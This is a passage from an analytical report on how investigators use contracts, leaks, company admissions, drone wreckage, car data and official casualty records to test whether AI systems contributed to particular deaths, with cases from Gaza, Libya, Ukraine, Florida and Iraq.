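An investigator who has an award number can file a freedom-of-information request for the statement of work, invoices, delivery schedules and training manuals. Citing the number makes the request harder to reject as too vague. Officials can still withhold classified material and trade secrets, and they usually consult the company before deciding. A training manual or support invoice is better evidence of use than a contract, because it suggests that someone installed the product and that someone needed help with it.

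Investigators can use customs data to trace hardware such as cameras, servers and the chips that end up in drones. US import records typically list the shipper, the recipient, the weight and a short description of the goods, and commercial services sell access to them. Investigators can't trace a model this way if an army uses it through the cloud, because that creates no customs record.

Company filings add a little more evidence. A listed company has to tell investors its revenue, subsidiaries and main risks, and it can face penalties for false statements, so its filings deserve more trust than its brochures. But a reported rise in revenue from government customers may include sales to a tax office as well as an air force. The Israeli research centre Who Profits combines such details into files on individual companies. Its file on Microsoft lists the defence ministry, the police and the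 prison service among the company's Israeli customers.

These records have their largest gaps on AI. The Pentagon favours Other Transaction Agreements for AI work, and Poulson points out that these are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov because they fall outside the ordinary procurement rules. The Pentagon's "frontier AI" awards to OpenAI and Anthropic took this form. Another federal database, FPDS.gov, was the main public source for more than $100 billion in military AI contracts until the Trump administration began phasing out anonymous access to it. An agency may also have used a tool even if a search finds no contract, because some use involves no purchase. BuzzFeed News reported in 2021 that staff at many US public agencies had tried the face-matching tool Clearview AI for free, sometimes without their superiors' knowledge.

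### What a contract line contains

In late May 2024 the Pentagon announced an award to Palantir USG for a prototype of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining Maven's outputs with other data. The brief announcement gives the buyer (the US Army), the product, the value ($480 million), the expected end date (May 2029) and the number of bidders (one). The Army would determine work locations and funding with each order. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling by $795 million.

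The sum is a ceiling, so the Army may spend much less. The military had Maven before the award date, because earlier contracts had paid for years of work on it. The locations, which an investigator of a particular strike would most want to know, had not been decided when the Army signed.

The announcement provides almost no evidence about whether Maven was used in any one strike, because the Army would have held the contract either way. In the earlier example of the bombed house, a leaked message tripled the odds that the targeting system was involved. Finding the contract should not change those odds for someone who already knows that the army has the system.

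Purchase records are more useful for ruling a system out than for showing that it contributed to a harm. If an army first received a tool in June, the tool did not choose a target in March, but the investigator still has to check for pilots, free trials and earlier versions.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The fullest test of company records so far concerns Microsoft's sales to the Israeli military. Those dealings were mostly not public, so the test began with leaks. In January 2025, Drop Site News and the Guardian, which worked with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on internal Microsoft documents. According to DCD, a trade publication on data centres, the documents indicated that the military's average use of storage on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, was 60% higher in the first six months of the war than in the four months before it. The military's use of Microsoft's AI and machine-learning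 tools reached 64 times the September 2023 level.

In February 2025, the Associated Press (AP) article *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reported from internal company data that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The data the military kept on Microsoft servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024.

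The multiples of 64 and 200 may be consistent, because the two reports may have used different baselines or counted different tools. If use peaked at 6,400 units, a baseline of 100 gives a multiple of 64 and a baseline of 32 gives 200. Readers can't tell from either figure how much the army used in absolute terms. They also can't tell what the use was for, because a translated phone call and a translated supply form both count as consumption.

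AP relied on people to learn what the army used Azure for. An Israeli intelligence officer said the army used it to compile, transcribe and translate material from mass surveillance, which staff could then check against the army's own targeting systems. One intelligence officer told AP that he had seen targeting mistakes where staff had relied on a faulty machine translation from Arabic into Hebrew. If he was right, an AI system's output contributed to those mistakes. But AP did not report which strikes he meant or whose translation software was at fault, and the company data did not specify which OpenAI models the army used. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military, which is compatible with the data because the army bought the models through Microsoft.

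In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) responded in an unsigned post. Fortune described it as apparently the company's first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war. Microsoft said that an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm, including interviews with dozens of employees, had found "no evidence to date" that the military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza. Microsoft also conceded that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds.

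The weight of a "no evidence" finding depends on how likely the review was to find evidence if it existed. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that the army used Azure to help select targets, and a one-in-five chance that the review would have noticed such use. If the review finds nothing, the reader's estimate that the army used Azure this way should fall only from 50% to about 44%.

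The review soon proved incomplete. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The Decoder put the volume at millions of calls a day. It added that leaked documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland, though it was unclear whether all of this belonged to Unit 8200. In extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, three Unit 8200 sources made the most serious allegation, that the storage platform had helped officers prepare deadly airstrikes. According to the Guardian, officers planning to hit someone in a crowded area could use it to examine calls by people nearby.

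The 11,500 terabytes can't be reliably converted into a number of calls. That much space would hold about 200 million hours of sound at 128 kilobits a second, a common setting for music files, or about two billion hours at the 13 kilobits a second of an older mobile phone standard. The space might also hold something other than sound.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that Microsoft had disabled a set of services to a unit within the Israeli defence ministry. He wrote that the review had found evidence supporting elements of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. The reviewers examined Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents and messages, but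 did not open the customer's files. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments.

Microsoft's concession is stronger evidence than the leaks, because a company has little reason to falsely concede such a thing about its own customer. It also casts doubt on the first review, since Microsoft already had records of its own sales in May but seems to have recognised what they meant only after reporters told it which unit, country and kind of data to look for.

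The withdrawal was the first known case of an American technology company cutting off services to the Israeli military during the war, according to Guardian extracts on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre site, and it left the wider commercial relationship in place. The Associated Press' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* reports that Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the unit from moving its work to other Azure subscriptions. In Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (October 2025), several rights groups asked the company to suspend any other business that was contributing to abuses.

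Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026 with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September, and nobody had opened the ministry's content. Microsoft promised closer checks before signing national security contracts and a review of how it oversees employees with foreign security clearances. It presumably made the second promise because an engineer with such a clearance may know how a customer uses a product but be forbidden to tell head office. The summary neither repeats nor withdraws Microsoft's May 2025 statement that it had found no evidence of harm. In May 2026 EFF, an American digital rights group, had complained that the company still had not disclosed exactly which services it suspended.

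Shehadi (2026), in *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza war*, used documents to report that the Israeli defence ministry was the buyer in the $125m contract, which dates from 2024. Microsoft did not confirm which services it had provided. In December, i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) covered a complaint by two advocacy groups, who say whistleblower evidence links data at Microsoft's Dutch facility to an Israeli government app that Palestinians use. A privacy regulator may be able to demand records that journalists cannot.

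The Israeli military almost certainly bought Microsoft's storage and AI services, and its use of them rose steeply during the war. One of its units very likely used them in connection with the surveillance of civilians, since insiders alleged this and Microsoft found enough support for the allegation to cut the unit off. The claim that the stored calls helped officers prepare strikes still rests on the word of three anonymous people. Even if they are right, an officer could have played back a stored call and picked a target from what he heard without using AI. For an AI system to have contributed, its output would have to have played a part, for example as a translation of the call or a search result that led him to it.

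### American suppliers and Chinese police

AP used a similar mixture of records in an investigation of China published in September 2025. Dake Kang and Yael Grauer drew on leaked emails and databases from a Chinese surveillance company, confidential government and corporate papers, procurement documents and the suppliers' Chinese-language advertising. They concluded that American companies had to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state. IBM, for instance, had worked with the Chinese defence contractor Huadi on a national policing system around 2009.

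Public tenders are unusually helpful because Chinese police forces have often named the foreign product they wanted. Advertising is easier to misread. AP found that in 2019 Dell used its Chinese social media account to promote a laptop with "all-race recognition". This is evidence of what Dell was willing to sell and to whom, but it doesn't establish that police used the laptop on anyone.

The passage of time also complicated the investigation, a problem the Microsoft case does not have. Landasoft, a Chinese company that had once distributed IBM's i2 police analysis software, later developed its own software for police in Xinjiang. IBM said it had ended relations with Landasoft in 2014 and that any abuse of older systems today was outside its control. If Landasoft's program helped the police pick out someone for detention in 2017, a sales record for i2 would show where the idea came from,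 but the police would have acted on the output of Landasoft's program. IBM might still bear some moral responsibility for what it taught its partner, but under the definition of contribution used here, its own system would not have contributed to the detention.

### Palantir and "reasonable grounds"

In June 2025 the United Nations published a report by Francesca Albanese, its Special Rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territory, about companies that profit from the occupation and the war. A special rapporteur is an independent expert appointed by the Human Rights Council, with far fewer staff than a fact-finding mission. In a sentence quoted by Middle East Eye, Albanese found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Palantir had provided predictive policing technology, infrastructure for building and deploying military software quickly, and its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which combines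 battlefield data for automated decision-making.

Taken literally, this finding is about supply, but it directly follows a passage on Lavender and the army's other target-generating tools, and a hurried reader could easily conclude that Palantir built or ran them. Palantir has denied that, saying that it had no relationship to Lavender or the Gospel, that both predated its partnership with the Israeli defence ministry, and that it was proud to support Israeli defence in other programmes. The denial covers only the two named systems, and the statement confirms that Palantir supplies something else.

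Albanese's passage relies on public statements more than on contracts. It cites the strategic partnership that Palantir announced with Israel in January 2024, a board meeting the company held in Tel Aviv that month, and a reply by its chief executive, Alex Karp, in April 2025. When a protester accused Palantir's technology of killing Palestinians, Karp answered, "mostly terrorists, that's true". Albanese treats the meeting and the reply as signs of what Palantir's leaders knew and intended.

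This is ample evidence of supply in general. A company that announces a wartime partnership with a defence ministry has almost certainly provided the ministry with something, and a Palantir executive told Bloomberg that the agreement was meant to support "war-related missions". Supply of the three specific tools is harder to establish. Their descriptions closely resemble Palantir's general product range, but that range shows what the company offers to any customer, not what Israel received. Without an order, an invoice or an identified user, the finding that Israel received each of the three is inferred from the partnership. That inference may well meet the reasonable-grounds standard, which is low, but it probably would not satisfy a civil court.

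Evidence of supply and public statements can together also support a modest finding that a system was used. An army at war that signs an agreement for war-related missions probably uses what it gets, and Karp did not deny to the protester that his company had a role in the killing. But his reply was improvised and named no product, place or date. Michael Steinberger's 2025 biography of Karp is better evidence because Steinberger had long access to the company. He wrote that Israel had used Palantir's technology in its 2024 operations in Lebanon. Further evidence would still have to connect that use to a specific attack.

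AP tried to make such a connection for a different attack in Lebanon. On 5 November 2023, an Israeli strike hit a car in the south of the country and killed three girls and their grandmother. In a longer version of AP's February 2025 report, an Israeli intelligence officer said AI had helped pinpoint all targets in the previous three years. He thought AI had probably pinpointed a house in this case, other intelligence could have placed a person there, and people in the target room would have decided to hit the car after it left. He was reasoning from the usual procedure, much as the insiders who described Lavender did, and he acknowledged that the error could have happened at any point.

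Purchase records could add very little to his account beyond confirming that the army had the cloud services and the translation tools by that date. The internal usage data are the most detailed company records in any of these cases, but as AP describes them, they measure only the army's total consumption. An investigator who obtained the figures for 5 November would learn roughly how much text the army had processed that day, but not whether anyone had translated a call from that house.

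## Examining recovered weapons, drones and cars

A drone that crashed where people died can be placed at the site, whereas a purchase record doesn't show whether the system had any part in a particular attack. If the drone's computer survived, its memory may hold the flight instructions, the software that steered it and a record of its last minutes. A decision-support system such as Lavender leaves no such evidence in a bombed flat, although investigators may find the missile, as they did after the strike on a school in Minab.

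### From wreckage to a log

Before anyone moves the wreckage, investigators make sure the explosive is safe, photograph the pieces where they lie and record the place and time. Only those photographs and the chain of custody connect a circuit board in a laboratory to one attack, because the board itself could have come from any drone.

The casing, engine and fins usually let a specialist identify the type of weapon and therefore how it was guided. After an attack on a military academy in Tripoli killed at least 30 people in January 2020, a technical committee of the Libyan defence ministry collected the fragments and identified a Blue Arrow 7, a Chinese missile with semi-automatic laser guidance. The UN Panel of Experts (2021), which monitors the arms embargo on Libya, reproduced the committee's report. Such a missile homes in on the reflection of a laser that an operator keeps pointed at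 the target, so the fragments alone were good evidence that a person had aimed it.

Smaller parts often carry a maker's name, a serial number and a date code. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation whose teams document weapons in war zones, photographs these markings and asks the manufacturer who bought the item. It then asks the buyer the same question, and so on until somebody doesn't answer. Date codes help even if no company replies, because the weapon must have been assembled after its newest part was made. The Insider, a Russian exile news site, reported that Ukrainian military intelligence (HUR) had found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The Jetson Orin is a small computer from the American chip company Nvidia that can run image recognition without a network connection. Markings on the recovered unit gave a manufacturing date of March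 2025, long after Western governments had restricted such exports to Russia.

Tracing establishes where a part came from and its earliest date of use. To learn what the part did, an examiner has to read its memory. Examiners usually copy every block of the chip or card, including areas the device treats as empty, using equipment that prevents any writing to the original. Computers commonly delete a file by removing its entry from an index and leaving the contents in place until new data overwrites them, so a full copy may contain files the device no longer lists. Switching the device on before copying it risks overwriting those files. Encryption or fire damage can make the data unreadable.

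The examiner searches the copy for a vision model, a large file of numbers that the software uses to label objects in the camera's images. A list of the objects it can label is often stored with it. Running the model on test photographs shows whether it recognises, say, a fuel tank, but not whether it was running on the day. Stored coordinates and pictures of terrain are evidence of what people prepared before the launch.

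A log is much better evidence. It might record that the software switched to automatic mode at a certain second, detected a truck with 80% confidence and turned toward it. An investigator can use such a log to tie the system's output to a particular attack. Without a log, the rest of the software can sometimes show that no person selected the target in flight, for instance if the program gives a person no way to do so and the drone has no receiver. But many programs have both a manual and an automatic mode, and investigators can't tell from the code which one was used.

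### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim about an autonomous weapon in combat rests on one paragraph of the Panel of Experts' report, published in March 2021. It describes a 2020 offensive in which forces of the Tripoli government, with Turkish support, drove back those of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar. The Panel wrote that "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating Haftar forces. Its example of an autonomous weapon was the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM that dives at its target and explodes. It also mentioned "other loitering munitions", which are drones that circle until they have a target. The Panel added that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition, and called this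 "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The word "or" leaves open the possibility that ordinary drones with remote pilots carried out all of these attacks. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do without a data link, but an operator may have had a link and used it. The Panel gave no date, place or victim for any attack by a Kargu-2. The "significant casualties" in the Panel's next paragraph are losses of air-defence systems.

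Even the date usually given for the drone's use is uncertain. Al-Monitor (2021) reported that it was likely used in March 2020, but the Panel gave a date only for the start of the offensive, 27 March. The Panel's table of embargo violations lists 27 May as the date it identified the transfer of the Kargu-2. The same table notes a confidence level above 80% for another Turkish drone, the Anka, based on images of wreckage, but has no remarks on the Kargu-2. The annex on the Kargu-2 is a single infographic. The Panel did not describe any flight log or memory recovered from a drone.

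The paragraph became news two months after publication, when the weapons researcher Zachary Kallenborn wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that "if anyone was killed" in an autonomous attack, it would likely be the first known case. Headlines about a first battlefield killing followed, though the articles under them were often more careful. KPBS (2021), carrying a story from the American broadcaster NPR, said that the Panel had not explicitly said the weapons killed anyone. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) noted that the Panel had not mentioned casualties or injuries. *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, treats the use of autonomous weapons as an established fact. Its quotation from the Panel leaves out the ordinary drones, which the Panel had given as an alternative to the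 autonomous weapons.

STM had advertised both an autonomous and a manual mode for the drone. STM's chief executive told Nikkei Asia soon afterwards that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Panel published nothing that contradicts it.

The Kargu-2 was very probably in Libya, but the published evidence does not establish that it attacked anyone autonomously. The law professor Hitoshi Nasu, in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), considered the debate about a first autonomous killing misguided, because commanders must obey the law of war whichever mode they use. That is a fair point about legal duties, but anyone trying to trace a death to a system's output still needs to know the mode, and in this case also whether anyone died.

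### Russian drones with Nvidia computers

Investigators in Ukraine have had far more to examine. In 2025 HUR published a breakdown of the V2U, a Russian attack drone with a Chinese-made minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin. HUR said the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Because the drone had only one satellite navigation module, HUR inferred that it navigated mostly by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. This is plausible, since both sides jam satellite signals, but it is an inference from the hardware.

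HUR also described a newer version of the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range drone, with a camera, a Jetson and a radio modem. The modem makes the Jetson weaker evidence of autonomy, because an operator who receives video through the modem can choose the target and leave the computer to keep the drone pointed at it. According to the independent Russian news site Meduza (2026), this was until recently the only way either army used machine vision on a large scale. Conflict Armament Research has also compared parts from Shahed wrecks, and found in 2023 that Russia had begun to build its own version. Comparing parts works well for studying production, but it doesn't show who or what selected a target.

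The first reported case with named civilian victims dates from 6 July 2026. A Molniya, a small Russian drone, flew toward a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Kramer (2026) investigated the attack for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic examiners told Kramer that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where its software would select the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

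The examiners found cameras and a Jetson Orin computer on the drones, but no antennas. Meduza reported that none of the drones, which flew in a group of about six, was transmitting radio signals. The memory was not encrypted, so the examiners could open the terrain images and the code, which they said showed the types of target the drone was trained to recognise.

| Finding | A pilot steered by radio | The drone flew to preset coordinates | Software selected the final target |
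|---|---|---|---|
| No antenna and no radio signal | Nearly rules it out | Fits | Fits |
| Camera and Jetson | Fits | Fits if the drone followed landmarks | Fits |
| Terrain images | Little need for them | Fits if the drone followed landmarks | Fits |
| Code for recognising propane tanks | Fits, as an aid to the pilot | Little need for it | Fits |

A pilot can also steer through a fibre-optic cable, which needs no antenna, but examiners would expect to find the spool. Software selection best explains the four findings together. A log of the last seconds would further support this explanation, but the officials described only images and code.

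It is also not entirely clear which drone each finding came from. Kramer wrote that the forensic team had examined wreckage from the deadly strike, and that the chip in that attack was unencrypted. But the debris officials showed reporters came from two drones that had not exploded. Meduza pointed out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, and The Insider said the Jetsons came from "other Russian drones".

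Investigators can reasonably infer what software one drone carried from other drones in the same raid, but the inference is less safe than it looks. Suppose that three of the six drones in a raid carry recognition software and that two of the six fail to explode. The chance that both duds carry the software is 3/6 × 2/5, or 20%. An investigator who found it in both could easily conclude that all six had it, even if the drone that killed someone had only flown to a set of coordinates.

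The drone also missed its target. According to The Insider, it failed to get around a building near the station. If the vision software was steering at that moment, it sent the drone into the wall and contributed to the deaths, whether or not it had recognised a tank. If the drone was still on the course its operators had programmed, the software may not have started selecting a target. People had chosen the petrol station, so the drone was autonomous only in choosing what to hit there.

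Sources outside the forensic team support some of the evidence. Nvidia confirmed from the Times' photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, and it had no reason to want its product identified in a Russian weapon. On 3 July, Kostenko (2026), citing a specialist known as Flash, reported on the Ukrainian site DSnews that Russia was using an autonomous Molniya on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. This was three days before the deaths, so the report cannot have been an attempt to explain the petrol station attack. But everything known about the code comes from one side in the war, and Gizmodo noted that Russia had not publicly acknowledged the incident.

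There are probably reasonable grounds to believe that software was guiding the drone when it hit the wall. The evidence that the software had selected the propane tanks is weaker. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. It is easier to support a claim that Russia was testing this technology than a claim that it contributed to the three deaths.

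Other accounts soon dropped these distinctions. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents whose summary is labelled "AI generated", counts the attack among the first "confirmed" cases. It also describes the drone as independently selecting and striking a petrol station, although people had selected the station and the drone did not reach it. In The Intercept, the editor's introduction to Gordon's *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) treats the autonomous killing as a fact and links to the Times. The Times, the OECD and The Intercept are not three independent sources, because their accounts all rest on the same investigation.

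That same summer, Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relayed a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian drone manufacturer said its autonomous quadcopters had killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut two years earlier. The manufacturer had sent ten of them toward the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. It knows its own software, so its account of how the drones operated deserves some weight, but it may also profit from a reputation for effective weapons. The claim came with no forensic evidence, and without the drones, footage or the names of the dead, an outsider can't check whether the drones were operating autonomously or whether they killed anyone.

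Even a complete examination in Zaporizhzhia might not identify the developer. Nvidia said that it does not sell the Jetson in Russia, but that resellers offer it widely and it cannot track each unit. Investigators may therefore be able to trace a serial number only as far as a shop in a third country. Nvidia also made only the computer, and neither Kramer nor The Insider names the person or company that trained the model to recognise propane tanks.

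### Benavides v. Tesla

Cars are better suited to this kind of examination because they usually survive the crash, the police or the owner can keep them, and their manufacturers have to answer to a court. In the clearest success so far, lawyers used a car's computer to prove what its driver-assistance system had done and that the manufacturer had held the evidence for years.

On the night of 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S ran past the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and seriously injured him. The driver, George McGee, had been using Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. He had dropped his phone and was looking for it.

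Police and lawyers soon realised that they needed the "collision snapshot" from the Autopilot computer (Jacobs, *Hacker's intervention exposes Tesla crash records, shifts legal precedent*). Electrek (2025) used the trial transcript to trace what happened to that file. Within about three minutes of the crash, the car had packed its sensor video, the messages between its components and other data into one file, uploaded it to Tesla and deleted its own copy. The police repeatedly asked for the data, but Tesla did not supply the snapshot and told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the data.

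The plaintiffs hired Alan Moore, an engineer who specialises in reconstructing accidents, to recover data from the computer. They also turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who had often extracted data from damaged Teslas. According to the Washington Post, quoted in FlowingData (2025), the hacker found the key data within minutes in a forensic copy of the computer's contents. The data had been marked for deletion but was still readable. He also confirmed that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

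That confirmation was as important as the data, because a company that says it has no record is usually hard to contradict from outside. Here the car had kept its own evidence of the upload. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along, according to the Post's article in The Spokesman-Review. Electrek called Tesla's conduct deception. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data was there, as reported in Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

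The recovered data gave the plaintiffs more than evidence that Autopilot was on. The hacker made an annotated video of what, by his account, the system had detected just before the crash. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* reports that the video includes the path the software had plotted, which ran straight through Angulo's vehicle. The couple had been standing behind reflectors and signs that marked the end of the road. No investigator of a drone strike has published a comparable record of what the system detected and how it planned to move in the seconds before a death.

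The recovery depended on somebody keeping the computer intact. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman explained that a small memory card behind the dashboard may hold data from as far back as the day the car was bought. The data can be extracted, but Tesla's proprietary format makes this slow and difficult. He advised that nobody touch the computer after a serious crash.

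None of this ended the dispute over causation. McGee had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. The percentages divide blame between two parties whose conduct the jury had already found to be causes. They do not measure how much Autopilot physically contributed to the crash, or the probability that it contributed at all.

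Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would set back road safety. At the end of August 2025, it asked the court to throw out the verdict. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused in February 2026, so the award stood, subject to appeal.

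## Two US strikes in Iraq and Syria

The people who investigated two US strikes in Iraq and Syria matched insiders' disclosures about the software to a documented victim by date and place. They had no device to examine, like the Tesla's computer, and no leaked targeting file. This method works only if someone has described the use of AI specifically enough to match it to a victim, which officials rarely do.

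### A student in al-Qaim

On 28 January 2024, an attack on a US base in Jordan killed three American service members. The United States blamed Iran-backed militias and retaliated on the night of 2 to 3 February. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, said it had struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria with more than 125 precision munitions. Airwars, in its record of the incident, quotes US officials as saying that the strikes hit seven facilities, three of them in Iraq, and took 30 minutes.

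One of the dead in al-Qaim was Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. According to his brother Anmar, a strike hit a parked car while Abdul-Rahman stood a few metres away. Airwars had already found his name in local news and condolence posts, and had also collected the single post that listed him among a brigade's "martyrs".

Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, gave an interview for Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," Moore said. Computer vision software detects and labels objects in images or video. The algorithms came from Project Maven and, in Bloomberg's paraphrase, had helped narrow down targets for the more than 85 strikes of 2 February. Moore stressed that Maven helped find possible targets but did not verify them,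 and that a person checked every step that involved AI. Such checks don't rule out a contribution, because the software may be the reason a person looked at a target.

The military admitted the death in stages. On 31 December 2024, the US-led coalition against Islamic State attributed two civilian deaths to a US strike "near Al-Qaim, Iraq and al-Mayadeen, Syria" in CJTF-OIR's *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (2024). The entry cites Airwars' case numbers, which identify the allegations the coalition had reviewed, but it doesn't specify where the two people died. Airwars had found no report of a civilian death in al-Mayadeen, only of a woman wounded by shrapnel at home, which suggested that both deaths occurred in al-Qaim. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties* (2025), released that July, listed only one death, of an adult man in al-Qaim, and gave no reason for the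 lower number.

The annual report doesn't name him. Airwars and the British newspaper The Independent found al-Rawi's family online and obtained a letter dated 29 January 2025, in which a US Air Force general offered condolences for the loss of "Abdul Rahman Khaled Al-Rawi". The Pentagon had written that the coalition contacted the family of its one acknowledged victim to express condolence, so the letter is about the strongest evidence an outsider could hope for that al-Rawi was that victim. The two-line letter does not describe the strike. The family says it has received no payment from the US military.

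In March 2026 the two organisations published their findings. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) presents al-Rawi as apparently the first civilian whom the US military had officially accepted killing in such a strike. The question mark in the title is justified because it was the journalists who connected the death to the use of AI. One part of the military had admitted the death and an official in another had described the use of AI, but nobody in the military had said both about the same strike.

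### "No indication" and "no way of knowing"

The reporters asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had followed the strike and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then wrote that the military had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

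The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, but an outsider can't rely on both. An investigator with no record of AI use will find no indication of it, and in that case the first answer isn't evidence that AI played no part. As with Microsoft's first review, a search that finds nothing is evidence only to the extent that it could have found something. If the investigation had an 80% chance of noticing Maven's involvement, a reader who first thought that involvement 50% likely should lower the estimate to about 17%. If the military has no way of knowing, the estimate should stay at 50%.

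The second answer is also odd because Central Command had announced more than 85 targets for the whole night, the same figure as in Bloomberg's report. If Moore was describing the whole night, a strike in al-Qaim that night was almost certainly among those she meant. The spokesperson may have used "the 85" loosely, to mean whichever strikes had involved AI.

The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) reports that Central Command also told the reporters it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of collateral damage. To check the vetting, somebody must have had some record of how the target was approved. That record might still omit where the first lead came from, much as Israeli intelligence reports did not show commanders whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a person. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University,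 drew the harsher conclusion that the military was not keeping a record of its targeting assessments. Alternatively, the record may exist on a system that the reviewers or the press office could not open. Legal duties to keep logs would address the lack of a record but not the lack of access to one.

Civilian harm reviews are unlikely to provide the missing information. Airwars has read hundreds of them, including files from the more than 1,000 that the military released to The New York Times in 2022, and reports that none explored the technology used to choose the target. Most of the Times files concern strikes that took place before Maven reached Iraq and Syria in December 2017, which makes this finding slightly less damning. But the Pentagon's instructions allow reviewers to examine the technology, since one stated purpose of a review is to identify and document the causes of the harm.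 For al-Qaim, the reviewers used intelligence reporting, imagery, open sources and information from Iraq's foreign ministry, but did not interview witnesses or visit the site.

Central Command said it couldn't confirm the use of AI in one strike, but it has confirmed using AI across a campaign. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast released later the same month (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson said a spokesperson had told her that the command was using a variety of AI tools to help generate "points of interest" in its war with Iran.

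None of this proves that Maven picked out the target of the strike that killed al-Rawi. Moore is a credible witness on the general point. She had reason to present the technology well, but in the same interview she volunteered that a different AI tool, which recommended weapons and the order of attack, had often done worse than people. But Bloomberg paraphrased her account of the strikes, and "helped to narrow down" could describe very different amounts of help. The report would fit Maven having flagged 30 of the 85 targets, which would mean about a 35% chance that it flagged one picked at random, or all of them, which would make the chance 100%.

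The target is also uncertain. Central Command listed its targets as command centres, weapons stores and similar facilities, while the family describes a strike on a parked car. The car may have been the target, or the missile may have been meant for something near it. Residents told Reuters that armed groups kept large amounts of weapons in the neighbourhood. An informant could have reported this without help from software. An unnamed US official mentioned a few "dynamic targets" that appeared as the mission began, and these may have been chosen through a different process from the planned ones.

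US officials have told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in some conditions, and Airwars mentions desert terrain like that of western Iraq. But low accuracy may not explain the death, because the family's account is also consistent with the software correctly identifying a militia's vehicle or store and the strike killing a man standing beside it.

### The van at Barisha

The second case began as a dispute about whether the victims were civilians, and the evidence about AI came more than six years later. On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a farm labourer, was in a van a few hundred metres away. He told NPR that two friends were driving him home from an olive press when US aircraft hit the van, and that the aircraft fired again after the men fled.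 His friends, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died, and Barakat lost his right hand.

The military rejected the claim of civilian harm. As NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) reported, it called the dead men combatants although it had found no weapons. It argued that the van had kept coming after warning shots.

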